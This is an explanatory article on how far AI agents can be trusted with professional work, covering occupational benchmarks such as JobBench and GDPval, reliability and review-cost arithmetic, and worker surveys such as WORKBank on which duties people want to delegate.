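# Can AI agents be trusted with complex professional work? What occupational benchmarks and experts' expectations show

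## What it means to trust an agent with professional work

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a spreadsheet program. In 2025 and 2026, companies and universities tested agents on work from dozens of occupations, and researchers asked people in those occupations which duties they would hand over. Whether an employer can rely on an agent for such work depends on several things, all of which can be seen in a single assignment.

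*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task in which a reporter at a regional news outlet in Connecticut is preparing a front-page story on lead in drinking water and children's health. The editor wants the evidence checked before publication. The reporter has test results from five water systems for 2020 to 2024, a state report on lead in children's blood, a factsheet on an earlier water crisis in Newark, notes from an interview with a doctor, and the editor's email. Two more sources, both from federal agencies, are on the web. The editor expects a memo of at most two pages, a workbook with three sheets of analysis, and a log of at least fifteen entries that records each claim's source and whether the evidence supports the claim.

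Much of the difficulty is in the records. Connecticut's figures in the federal data stop at 2019, and for 2017 they cover only 1,666 children, of whom 5.6% had raised lead levels. In 2018, the data covered nearly 20,000 children and the share was 0.6%. Someone reading the table in a hurry would mistake this change for an emergency followed by a dramatic recovery. The state also publishes a list of high-risk communities, which includes all five cities in the water records. But it bases the list on new poisoning cases, the age of housing and income, not on lead in the water, so a reporter who cites the ranking as evidence against the water supply would be wrong.

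If the editor gives the job to an agent and it returns a package that looks complete, the editor would want to know, before relying on it, whether agents usually get such packages right, whether this agent would do as well next month with different records, how long a colleague would need to check the result, and what would happen to the paper if the check missed something.

### The parts of a test

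A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory from one call to the next and cannot open a file. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and memory, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. When the model produces a request to open the water records, the scaffold opens them, adds the contents to the model's next input, and repeats the cycle until the model delivers a final result or time runs out. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) separates the scaffold (instructions, tool descriptions, memory) from the "harness" that runs the loop, whereas United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses both words for the same surrounding layer. The broad sense is more useful for reading test scores, because a score always belongs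 to a model and a scaffold together. Tool permissions, the handling of long inputs and the rules for retrying a failed step can all change how often an agent succeeds and what it costs, as *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) points out for software work.

An occupational benchmark is a fixed set of tasks taken from real occupations, with a rule for scoring the results. Several benchmarks start from O\*NET, a U.S. Department of Labor database that describes occupations by their tasks, skills and other characteristics. The department updates it every year from surveys of workers. One duty O\*NET lists for reporters is checking reference materials, such as public records, to obtain relevant facts, and the Connecticut assignment is based on it. It is better to judge an agent by duty than by job, because a reporter's work includes both interviewing the doctor and checking the doctor's claims against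 the state's numbers, and there is no reason to expect an agent to be equally suited to both.

A deliverable is the finished product that a task calls for. In the Connecticut example, it is the memo, the workbook and the log. To score a deliverable, test designers often write criteria. Each criterion is a single check that the work passes or fails, such as whether the workbook gives the right change in lead levels for every water system. A rubric is a weighted group of criteria. An automated judge is a language model that grades deliverables in place of a human expert, usually to save money.

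### Four questions inside one word

Most benchmarks report an agent's mean score over a few dozen or a few hundred tasks. The score may be the weighted share of rubrics that the work satisfies, the share of comparisons in which a professional finds the agent's work at least as good as a colleague's, or the share of projects that a paying client would accept. Li and colleagues report that in 2026 GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% in OpenAI's own comparisons with professionals' work and 38.9% on JobBench. In the tax test that Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* describes, the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. These figures can all be correct, but each is a mean over many tasks, so the editor can't tell from it whether one particular story is reliable.

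Two agents can both succeed nine times in ten but differ in how far an employer can trust them. One may always fail on the same tenth of its tasks, such as those with scanned documents, while the other fails at random. The employer can keep scanned documents away from the first agent but has no similar way to avoid the second agent's failures. If those failures are independent, the second agent has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting a monthly report right five times in a row.

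Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use this kind of contrast to argue that reliability needs measures of its own. They borrow four from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- consistency, whether the agent behaves the same way when the same task is repeated;
- robustness, whether it copes with a rephrased instruction or a tool that fails;
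- predictability, whether its stated confidence matches its actual success;
- safety, which they define narrowly as a limit on how severe the failures are.

When an agent succeeds 60% or 90% of the time, that average doesn't show how consistent it is, because the same average can come from very different patterns of failure. Measuring consistency separately would be redundant for an agent that never fails, since it would also be perfectly consistent.

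An employer can compensate for an unreliable agent by having somebody check its work, and then the price of checking becomes part of the calculation. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, wrote that price down. Let H be the time a professional needs to do the task unaided, M the time the agent takes, R the time the professional needs to review the agent's attempt, and w the chance that the attempt is good enough. A professional who tries the agent once, and does the whole job personally if the attempt is poor, can expect to spend

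M + R + (1 − w) × H.

This is less than H only when w is greater than (M + R) / H. Professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do these tasks and 109 minutes to review an attempt. If the agent's running time is negligible, its work must therefore be acceptable more than about 27% of the time (109/404) to save any time. The required success rate rises with review time, whatever the quality of the agent.

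The formula accounts for the reviewer's time, but it also assumes that the reviewer always recognises bad work, which people don't. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses research on overreliance, in which people accept incorrect AI output, and notes that participants checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. This makes the reporter's source log more valuable than it looks. Because it lists a file and page for every figure, a colleague can look up the suspicious 5.6% in a minute or so. Without it, the colleague would have to reconstruct the analysis, and may well accept the figure without checking it.

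Firms can also afford only so much review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sets out a theoretical model in which the cost of producing work with AI falls faster than the cost of having humans verify it. In the model, competition pushes firms to use unchecked output rather than wait for reviewers. The model describes this incentive but doesn't measure how far firms act on it. *Beyond Code Generation* describes a similar pattern in software, where companies often budget for AI licences before they budget for the capacity to verify the AI's output.

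Some errors will get past any affordable review, and they vary widely in severity. The newspaper can fix a mislabelled column in the source log in a minute. If it prints the 2017 figure as a finding, it owes its readers a correction, and parents may already have worried about their tap water when the danger was old paint. Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals classify an agent's deliverables that lost to a human's version as usable but weaker, unfit for use, or catastrophic. Catastrophic errors include a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. The researchers concede that their calculation of savings leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which in some fields could outweigh everything else in it.

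The usual way to combine frequency and severity is to multiply them. Rabanser and colleagues compute risk as the probability that an agent breaks a rule times the average severity when it does, with a weight of 0.25 for a minor violation and 1 for a serious one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) gives the same formula and adds that severity tends to be heavy-tailed, with most failures harmless and a few disastrous. The product can hide the disastrous failures. An agent that commits a minor violation on 4% of its tasks has the same risk score, 0.01, as one that commits a serious violation on 1%, though it is hard to imagine a hospital or bank being indifferent between them. Rabanser and colleagues partly address this by keeping safety out of their overall reliability score, so that good marks elsewhere cannot offset it.

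How much each of these matters depends on what happens to the work next. If an editor reads every line before it goes to print, the case for using an agent rests mostly on average quality and the cost of review. If the agent's figures go straight onto the outlet's website, consistency and severity matter far more, because nobody checks for failures before readers see them. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be a good assistant but unacceptable without supervision. A single benchmark score usually measures only the average quality of the work. Li and colleagues advise strongly against using JobBench to decide whether an AI system can replace workers or operate without human oversight in high-stakes settings.

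### Two kinds of expert

Studies of AI at work often rely on "experts", a word that covers two groups with different knowledge. Practitioners do the job, so they know which duties take up their time, which ones they would gladly give up, and what competent work looks like. AI specialists build or study agents, so they know what current systems can and cannot do.

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 workers in 104 occupations how much they would want AI to take over particular duties of their own, and asked 52 AI specialists how far existing agents could perform the same duties. They surveyed both groups because workers, however well they know the task, may have seen little of what agents can do. AI specialists, in turn, may lack experience of the work itself, such as having to defend a front-page story to an editor.

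The ambiguity of the word "experts" can mislead a reader. When Li and colleagues write that experts want fact-checking delegated, they are reporting what practitioners want, not predicting that agents will do it well. The professionals behind GDPval, who had fourteen years of experience on average, are also practitioners, but they wrote the tasks, and others from the same occupations graded the results. They are qualified to judge whether a given piece of work is good, but have no special authority on what the next generation of agents will be able to do.

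### What each kind of evidence can show

Surveys can show where practitioners would welcome help and where AI specialists expect agents to be able to do the work. Both kinds of survey record opinions at a particular date. Finding out what agents actually do requires giving them work and checking the results.

Grading by rubric is good at locating errors. It can show, for example, that a memo is sound but a workbook is wrong, and it makes agents easy to compare because they all face the same checks. However, graders find only what the rubric covers. In a blind comparison, a practitioner sees an agent's deliverable beside a human professional's, without labels, and says which is better. The practitioner can then consider tone, layout and judgment, which are hard to put in a rubric. But Brand and Burnham (2026) observe in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that little is known about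 how graders make these choices, particularly whether they think like a customer with money at stake or respond to superficial polish.

Other tests give an agent a whole freelance project, and evaluators judge the result as a reasonable client would. This standard is strict, since a client has little use for a mostly finished animation, and it is closer than a checklist to the decision an employer makes. Tests of long workflows measure whether an agent can keep its work coherent over many dependent steps, where a misread figure at the start can make all the later work wrong. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) cites one such test, Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional workflows in 55 fields.

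Testers can distinguish a dependable agent from one that succeeded by luck only through repeated runs. They give the agent the same task several times, sometimes rewording the instructions or deliberately breaking a tool, and record how much the outcome changes. This multiplies the cost of a test by the number of runs.

Observation in workplaces is the only one of these methods that covers reviewers, deadlines and the mistakes that reach a customer. It is also the messiest, because an office that adopts agents tends to change other things at the same time, which makes it hard for researchers to tell what caused what. Its advantage is that it includes what the benchmarks leave out. Brand and Burnham note that the tasks in the tests they examined are well defined and largely self-contained, with one fixed set of instructions and no chance to ask questions. In a real newsroom, the Connecticut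 reporter's editor would have read the first draft and wanted a different story.

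## Surveys of what workers want AI to do

The largest record of which tasks workers would hand over to AI is WORKBank, a database that Shao and colleagues at Stanford University built from a survey they ran between January and May 2025. It covers 844 O\*NET tasks, and JobBench later used it to choose its test tasks. The meaning of its figures depends heavily on how the researchers worded their questions and whom they asked.

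### How the researchers collected the ratings

O\*NET lists 18,796 tasks in 923 occupations. Shao and colleagues wanted only work that software could conceivably do, so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, judge which occupations mainly involve computers and which tasks in those occupations a person could finish on a computer. They also dropped tasks that people do less than once a month, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations.

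They then recruited 1,678 people in the United States: 1,060 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies; 184 through the freelance marketplace Upwork; and 434 through LinkedIn and flyers. They kept only occupations with at least ten respondents, which left the final sample of 1,500.

Each respondent began with a short spoken interview. They described their job and tools, how they do the three tasks that take up most of their time, and how they imagined using AI in their daily work. Software transcribed the answers, and respondents could correct the text as they went. The researchers wanted people to have their actual working days in mind before giving any numerical answers, and they used speech because it is quicker than typing.

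Respondents then rated tasks from their own occupation, skipping any they had never done. For each task, they first said how worried they would be about losing their job if an AI could do it, and how much they enjoyed the task, leaving pay aside. They then answered the main question, which begins "If an AI can do this task for you completely", by rating how much they would want the AI to do it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). This rating is the worker's automation desire for that task.

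The 52 AI specialists were 25 doctoral students, 6 postdoctoral researchers, 6 professors and 15 people from industry. At least two of them rated each task for how far existing agents could do it. Their agreement, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.539. The formula is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the raters might as well have answered at random. At 0.539, the specialists disagreed a little less than half as much as chance would produce. A common rule of thumb treats about 0.67 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. The capability ratings therefore carry real information, but a single task's rating could easily have come out differently with two other specialists.

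### Which duties workers would hand over

For 46.1% of tasks, workers' average desire for AI to do them was above 3, the midpoint of the scale. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less.

When workers rated a task 3 or higher, the researchers asked why and let them choose several reasons. The most common reason, given in 69.38% of these answers, was that automation would free their time for higher-value work. Repetitiveness and a chance to improve quality each came up in 46.6%, and stress in 25.5%. The tasks at the top of the ranking fit these reasons. They include scheduling appointments with clients for tax preparers (an average of 5.00) and recording corrections to past pay for payroll clerks (4.60). At the bottom are tracing lost baggage for ticket agents (1.50) and writing stories or newsletters for editors (1.60).

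Workers in different occupations can rate similar work very differently. Online merchants gave calculating their revenue and expenses a 4.40, while accountants gave preparing and examining financial records a 1.75. This may be because merchants see bookkeeping as a distraction from selling, whereas it is the core of an accountant's profession. Across all tasks, workers tended to want less automation of work they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) and of work whose loss they thought would threaten their job (−0.22), though neither correlation is strong.

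Arts, design and media stood out, with positive ratings for only 17.1% of tasks. In interviews, some workers in the field still wanted AI's help with parts of their work. One art director wanted it to make the workflow less tedious, including by sorting photographs, but added: "No content creation." Another respondent, who manages artists' projects, would use it to summarise tasks or tighten prose, but never to replace the artists.

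The ranking of individual tasks deserves less weight than the overall pattern. Shao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that separates differences between tasks from differences between people rating the same task. After adjusting for respondents' demographics and attitudes, the task explained only about 5% of the remaining variation. Two payroll clerks often differ more over the same duty than payroll clerks and tax preparers differ, on average, over different duties. The 7,016 ratings also average at most about eight per task. Ratings of the same task have a standard deviation of roughly 1.1, so an average of eight has a standard error of about 0.4, enough to move many tasks across the midpoint.

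### Setting desire against capability

Workers' desire to hand a task to AI was only weakly correlated with specialists' ratings of whether an agent could do it (Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.17).

Shao and colleagues divided the tasks into four zones by whether desire and capability were high or low.

| Zone | Workers' desire | Rated capability | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
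| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.1% |
| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

They consider the Green Light tasks the best candidates for deployment and urge caution with the Red Light tasks, which agents could do but people would rather keep. Better agents would be most welcome for the R&D Opportunity tasks.

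The two high-desire zones together hold 55.8% of tasks, but only 46.1% of tasks have an average rating above 3, so the zones must include some tasks rated at or below the midpoint. Many tasks are near the middle, so the exact position of the dividing line matters. The researchers repeated the exercise on 238 tasks where workers agreed more and felt more strongly, and the shares barely changed (41.6% in the Green Light zone, 31.1% in the Red Light zone). This supports the overall proportions, but it doesn't show that any particular task is in the right zone, and tasks picked for their clear ratings are the least likely to be misplaced.

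The researchers also used the zones to criticise investment. They had a language model match start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks, and 41.0% of the matches fell in the Red Light and Low Priority zones. Those zones hold 44.2% of the tasks, so the matches were spread about as they would be if founders had ignored workers' wishes. The figure does not show that investment favours unwanted automation.

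### How much human involvement workers expect

Automation desire treats a task as something to hand over or keep. To describe the arrangements in between, Shao and colleagues introduced the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

- H1: the agent does the task entirely alone;
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best work;
- H3: human and agent are equal partners and together do better than either would alone;
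- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully;
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Each level describes a different role for the software, and a higher level is not better in itself. Unlike an H1 agent, an agent designed for H3 needs good ways to communicate with its human partner.

Workers chose H3 more often than any other level in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group that mostly chose H5. The specialists were more willing to let the agent work alone, and chose H1 most often in 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Workers wanted more human involvement than the specialists thought necessary on 47.5% of tasks, the same amount on 26.9%, and less on the rest. Shao and colleagues report on the project's website that the workers' level was two steps higher than the specialists'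 on 16.4% of tasks.

The gap is widest in a few occupations. Financial examiners, who check that banks and other institutions obey the law, mostly chose H4, while specialists chose H1. Aerospace engineers chose a lower level than specialists did, H3 rather than H5.

The question asked how much collaboration would be *needed* to complete the task effectively, although the researchers label the answer the "desired" level. The 47.5% therefore may not reflect workers wanting to keep control. A financial examiner who answers H4 may be protecting the job, or may know that half the relevant facts come out in conversation with the bank's staff. The survey can't separate these explanations, and if the second is correct, the specialists underestimated the work.

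The spoken interviews suggest some reasons for the caution. When asked how they imagined using AI, 28.0% of respondents voiced fears or negative views. Of those, 45.0% (about 12.6% of all respondents) doubted the accuracy, capability or reliability of AI, 23.0% feared losing their job, and 16.3% mentioned missing human qualities. Respondents were not asked about trust, so the 12.6% counts only those who raised the matter themselves. Some of the people who welcomed AI also had doubts. One wanted it as a research assistant but added, "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy."

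### What a high rating means

The desire question asks workers to assume that the AI can already do the whole task. This separates their wishes from their doubts about current software, which is useful for deciding what to build. But a rating of 5 doesn't mean that a worker would accept today's agents. A payroll clerk who wants AI to take over correcting payslips may still object to an agent that gets one correction in ten wrong.

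Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School measured how much such an assumption can matter. In October 2025 research summarised in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they asked 2,357 US adults about a sample of 940 occupations, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that outperformed people at lower cost. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. For a few, such as clergy, childcare workers and therapists, better performance made no difference, because respondents thought it wrong to use AI there at all. They surveyed the public about whole occupations, whereas WORKBank's respondents rated their own duties, so the figures can't be applied directly to WORKBank. But they suggest that many people who accept automation in a hypothetical question would not accept it with current systems.

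Respondents may not fully accept the supposition that the agent can do the task, either. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults nearly the same question, and also how much they trusted an AI agent with each task. After adjusting for other factors, each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with 0.47 points more desire for the agent to do the task. Trust would probably matter less if respondents had taken the agent's ability for granted. Trust can also depend on other things, such as what an agent does with private data, but concern about privacy had no independent link with desire in the same analysis. Some of WORKBank's low ratings may therefore reflect doubts about performance that the wording did not remove.

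The capability ratings have become outdated faster than the workers' wishes. In early 2025 the specialists put about three-quarters of the tasks on the high-capability side, but newer agents have long since replaced the ones they rated. If they rated the newer agents higher, some tasks would move from the R&D Opportunity zone to the Green Light zone, and others from the Low Priority zone to the Red Light zone. The second shift would increase the number of tasks that software could take over against workers' wishes, even if those wishes stayed the same.

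About three-quarters of the people recruited came from Prolific and Upwork. They were spread across sectors much like the US workforce, though they were somewhat younger. People who find paid work online are probably more comfortable with software than their colleagues, but freelancers may feel more threatened by competition from AI, so it is hard to say whether the sample is more or less favorable to AI than workers in general. Shao and colleagues add that some workers may have hidden their real views for fear of losing their jobs or being watched.

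### Surveys since late 2025

Shao and colleagues had not announced a second round of WORKBank by May 2026, so there is no direct measure of how opinions about the same tasks have changed. Wheeler and colleagues' survey, which ran from April to July 2026, is the closest to a repeat. Its respondents had all used AI before, and each rated one randomly chosen activity from each of nine areas of life. They chose to hand over the entire task in 11.1% of answers about workplace activities, compared with 25.3% for communication and 21.1% for travel. The average workplace rating was 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means "a moderate amount".

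WORKBank's tasks also clustered around the middle of the scale. The two surveys are only loosely comparable, because respondents in the later one judged general workplace scenarios instead of duties from their own occupation. Still, the results give no sign that another year of progress had made people eager to give up whole tasks. Across all nine areas, respondents in the later survey trusted an AI agent less (3.02 out of 5) than a human worker (3.41) or a human working with an AI (3.43).

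Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) refine the finding that people want to hand off dull tasks. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, they reused WORKBank's questions with 202 US workers and 171 tasks. They also asked whether each task felt pointless, unnecessary or done only for appearances, a measure based on the anthropologist David Graeber's writing on "bullshit jobs". A one-standard-deviation increase in this score was associated with a 0.39-point increase in desire for automation. Workers also thought such tasks needed less human involvement, and cared less about whether an agent could explain what it had done, as long as it was quick and simple.

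This combination is awkward for anyone deciding how far to trust an agent. The tasks with high scores included processing loan applications and reviewing legal documents. A bank employee may find loan forms meaningless, but they matter to an applicant whom the bank wrongly turns down, and the error is harder to find if the agent doesn't explain its decisions. Ghia and colleagues acknowledge that tasks people find pointless can still serve compliance or accountability, and that they measured workers' beliefs about feasibility, not agents' performance.

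*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) also surveyed 202 workers on 171 O\*NET tasks. The workers associated creativity, autonomy and enjoyment more with the tasks most exposed to AI than with the less exposed ones. Agents may therefore end up doing some of the work that people would rather keep.

Workers' expectations of what AI will be able to do far exceed their desire to hand everything over to it. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 users of its Claude models, starting in April 2026. Over a third expected that within 12 months AI would be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks on its own. Respondents with at least fifteen years' experience put the share of their tasks that AI could already do about ten percentage points lower than those in their first year did. Respondents most often named judgment and an understanding of context as things AI would never manage.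 The sample is far from typical because it consists of regular Claude users, about 30% of them in computing and mathematical jobs, which make up 4% of US employment. Even in this group, over half hoped for a future of working alongside AI or of careers that still matter.

Scientists were more sceptical. Anthropic (2025) had an AI system interview 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, and trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the scientists' interviews. One information security researcher said that having to confirm every detail defeats the purpose of giving an agent the work. A mathematician had found that checking the AI's work took about as long as doing the job unaided.

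Software developers use agents more than most professions do, and their habits suggest what happens once agents become common. Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, reported in May that agent use had risen from 31% to 59% in a year. Yet 63% of respondents said they rarely or never let an agent run entirely on its own. The survey had 1,100 respondents, according to eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss*. In the site's 2025 survey, 87% were worried about the accuracy of agents' output, The Decoder reported. Our World in Data cautions that people volunteer for Stack Overflow's annual survey, mostly after seeing it on the site. The shorter May survey probably has the same selection bias.

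Two surveys of executives asked different questions about trust in AI agents. Fortune (2025) covered a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, in which 6% said they fully trusted agents to run core business processes autonomously and 43% trusted them only with limited or routine work. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers, in which 66% said they trusted agentic AI. Trusting a technology in general requires much less confidence than letting it run core processes unattended, so the rise from 6% to 66% does not measure growing confidence. Companies that sell automation or AI products paid for both surveys.

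The best evidence on how employees in general use AI comes from Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026). The research institute and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026, from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly sampling addresses. A fifth said AI now did all or most of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. But AI usually helped with only part of a task. Only 10% of people who design computer systems or software had it do all or nearly all of that work, and the share was below 7% for each of the other nine tasks in the survey.

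Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026), 86% of AI users said they treat AI output as a starting point and not a final answer. These results are consistent with people checking drafts carefully and finding little to change, but also with people believing they check when they mostly don't. Epoch AI notes that the amount of editing does not directly measure quality, and neither survey had an independent expert look for mistakes that respondents missed.

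## JobBench, a test built from work that experts want to delegate

WORKBank recorded which duties people would hand over to an agent, but didn't test agents on them. For JobBench, Li and colleagues turned duties from the survey into assignments with source files, deliverables and an answer key. In May 2026 they published results for 36 combinations of model and scaffold. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, scored 45.9%. JobBench gives no credit for a part of the work that is nearly right, so an agent can get most of the facts in an assignment right and still score below half.

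### From survey ratings to tasks

Li and colleagues began with occupations whose duties had an average automation desire above 3. They ranked these by total wages, using 2024 US government figures, and ended up with 35. Within each occupation, they kept only duties that also rated above 3 and that they could digitise, support with materials and evaluate.

Wages therefore helped decide what JobBench covers, although its designers present it as an alternative to benchmarks that select work for its economic value. A small or badly paid occupation had little chance of inclusion, even if its members were eager to delegate. The rating cut-off is also too low to select only the work that experts "most want" an agent to handle, which is how the tasks are described. Nearly half of WORKBank's tasks pass it, with ratings above 3. The reporters' duty behind the Connecticut assignment is rated 4.00, but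 the lawyers' duty behind another task, studying statutes and court decisions, is rated only 3.17. So few people rated each duty that a second survey could easily put the lawyers' duty below the cut-off.

To write the tasks, the team recruited practitioners through Prolific, where the pool averaged 26.5 people per occupation, and through Upwork, where it considered only freelancers with a job success rate above 90%. The practitioners outlined a scenario, the deliverables, the difficulties hidden in the evidence and the standards the work should meet. The team then used AI to help expand each outline into a complete task with instructions, reference files and rubrics.

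Each draft task went through three checks. First, an AI agent audited it for contradictions between the instructions and the files, implausible scenarios and incorrect rubrics. Human annotators then polished the instructions, removed weak rubrics and gave their verdict on the task. Finally, the researchers ran different agents on the task several times and kept it only if the runs together passed more than 90% of its rubrics. Of the candidate tasks, 71% passed all three checks.

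The trial runs remove rubrics that nobody could satisfy, for example because the answer key is wrong. But they can't distinguish an impossible rubric from a very hard one, so they also remove tasks that no agent can do yet. JobBench may therefore leave out some of the work that agents do worst.

The finished benchmark has 130 tasks, split evenly between a main set and an easy set. It includes 502 reference files and 4,631 criteria, an average of 35.6 criteria per task. Just over half of the main set's files are public records, such as federal statistics and court filings, and the researchers synthesised the rest. The easy tasks use only real files, need no web search, contain fewer conflicts between sources and require fewer deliverables. Leaderboard scores come from the main set.

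The tasks resemble the preparatory work that takes up much of a professional's day. In one, a lawyer in North Carolina has to advise the owners of six short-term rentals on a town's settlement offer. The town's letter relies on a federal court decision which, read in full, also strikes down a residency rule much like the town's own. In another, a web administrator has to reconstruct a cyberattack from server logs and identify which security fixes were missing, though the company had recorded them all as complete. Li and colleagues contrast these tasks with those in GDPval, where the reporter's task is to edit an article from an already assembled packet of sources.

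### How the scoring works

JobBench uses chained rubrics. A chained rubric earns its points only if every criterion in it passes. If w is the weight of a rubric, and z is 1 when all its criteria pass and 0 otherwise, the score for a task is

score = Σ(w × z) / Σw,

where the sums run over all the task's rubrics. The benchmark score is the plain average of the task scores. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that an agent gets no credit for a right answer that it reached by a wrong inference.

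The Connecticut assignment on lead in drinking water has eight rubrics worth 60 points.

| Subject of the rubric | Points | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the five cities are on the state's high-risk list | 8 | 3 |
| Change in lead levels in the water, 2020 to 2024 | 8 | 3 |
| Connecticut's blood-lead data compared with national totals | 10 | 3 |
| Blood-lead test results for each city | 6 | 3 |
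| Format and coverage of the source log | 8 | 4 |
| The law that lowered Connecticut's blood-lead threshold | 6 | 3 |
| Lead pipes still to be replaced in each system | 8 | 3 |
| Readings above the current and future legal limits | 6 | 4 |

To earn the 10 points for the national comparison, the workbook must mark Connecticut's figures for 2020 to 2022 as missing and give the correct state and national figures for 2017 to 2019. In 2018, for instance, 0.6% of the Connecticut children in the data had at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, compared with 1.3% nationally. To meet the last criterion, the workbook must explain that the state's alarming 5.6% for 2017 comes from a very small group of children, and that figures for a newer threshold of 3.5 micrograms exist only at national level and only for 2022.

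If an agent gets every number right and warns about the 2017 figure but leaves out the note on the newer threshold, it loses all 10 points, and its score for the task falls from 100% to 83%. An agent that presents the 2017 figure as a health emergency loses the same 10 points. Yet the editor would add the missing note in a minute, while the false emergency could ruin the story.

The assignment also includes conflicting information that requires judgment. Waterbury's water reached 16.1 parts per billion of lead in late 2023, above the federal action level of 15. Yet according to the state report, water was not the lead hazard in any of the homes that inspectors investigated. Both can be true because home inspections and system-wide water monitoring measure different things, but a reporter has to explain this to readers. The doctor claims that referrals rose by 30% after the state lowered its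 threshold, while state figures show that the prevalence of raised lead levels rose by about 66% from 2022 to 2023. The doctor may be describing only one clinic. The editor also wants a numerical comparison with Newark, where lead levels peaked at 47.9 parts per billion, about three times Waterbury's.

These conflicts are among seven "reasoning challenges" that Li and colleagues list for the task. The eight rubrics mostly check figures, dates, the contents of lists and file formats. None checks how the memo handles the home inspections, the doctor's claim, the Newark comparison or a further challenge about differences between racial groups. An agent could therefore earn all 60 points with a memo that draws the wrong conclusion about water and old paint, even though the editor had raised concerns about that question.

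Some of the criteria are open to dispute. According to one, the workbook should reflect a column in the water records that marks Hartford's 2024 readings as breaches of the 15-parts limit, but the same rubric gives those readings as 11.8 and 10.4, both below the limit. A data-entry task requires the label "transposition" for a price of $108.00 entered in place of $180.00, but "typo" for $5.05 in place of $5.50, although both errors swap two neighbouring digits. An agent that applies the labels consistently could lose 10 of that task's 92 points. Both tasks had passed the audit, the human review and the trial runs.

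An automated judge decides whether the work meets each criterion. In the May results, the judge was xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which read the text of the deliverables one rubric at a time and received images only when a rubric needed them. Li and colleagues compared it with Claude Opus 4.5, and the two judges' overall scores were within 0.7 points of each other. Using Grok cut the cost of grading a full run from around $40 to about $2.

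This comparison supports using the cheaper judge, but it doesn't show that either judge agrees with human experts, who might find both too lenient or too pedantic on the same decisions. It also concerns averages, in which errors can cancel. If a judge wrongly passes one rubric and wrongly fails another of equal weight, the overall score doesn't change. An employer who wants to know whether a particular memo is sound needs the individual decisions to be right.

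### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing credit

To illustrate how severe chained rubrics are, suppose an agent passes each criterion 90% of the time and its failures are independent. It would pass a rubric with three criteria 73% of the time (0.9³), but it would pass all 24 criteria in a package of eight such rubrics only 8% of the time (0.9²⁴). On the Connecticut task, which has 26 criteria, it would produce a flawless package about 6% of the time, and its expected score would be about 71%.

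Real failures aren't independent, since an agent that opens the wrong version of a table will fail several criteria at once and may pass all the others. If an agent passes each of a rubric's three criteria 90% of the time, its pass rate on the whole rubric could be between 70%, if the failures never coincide, and 90%, if they always do. Assuming independence gives a result close to the low end. Clustering matters even more for a complete package, because an agent whose failures all fell on the same few tasks could deliver flawless work on most of the others.

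Under the same assumption, a rubric pass rate of 45.9% corresponds to passing about 77% of criteria if each rubric has three, or about 82% if each has four. An agent that scores 45.9% on JobBench may therefore pass roughly four out of five checks, and the same work would score much higher on a test with partial credit. This is one reason, unrelated to task difficulty, why JobBench scores are so much lower than those of some other occupational benchmarks.

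Neither way of counting is ideal for an editor, because partial credit makes a package with one disastrous error look almost perfect, and chained rubrics make a package with eight trivial omissions look worthless. An employer would most like to know how many packages somebody could use after a quick review, which an average of rubric points doesn't measure.

### Results in May 2026

Li and colleagues ran each agent without human help in an isolated folder. The agent could search the web but could not ask questions, and it had to finish within 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 45.9, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 42.7 and GPT-5.4 with 38.9, both run in Codex CLI. No model outside the Claude and GPT families scored above 19, and the lowest, Grok 4.2 Fast, scored 4.4.

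The order of the top two agents could be partly due to chance. If an agent's scores on individual tasks typically vary by about 25 points around its average, its average over 65 tasks has a standard error of about 3 points, which is roughly the gap between the top two. The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance.

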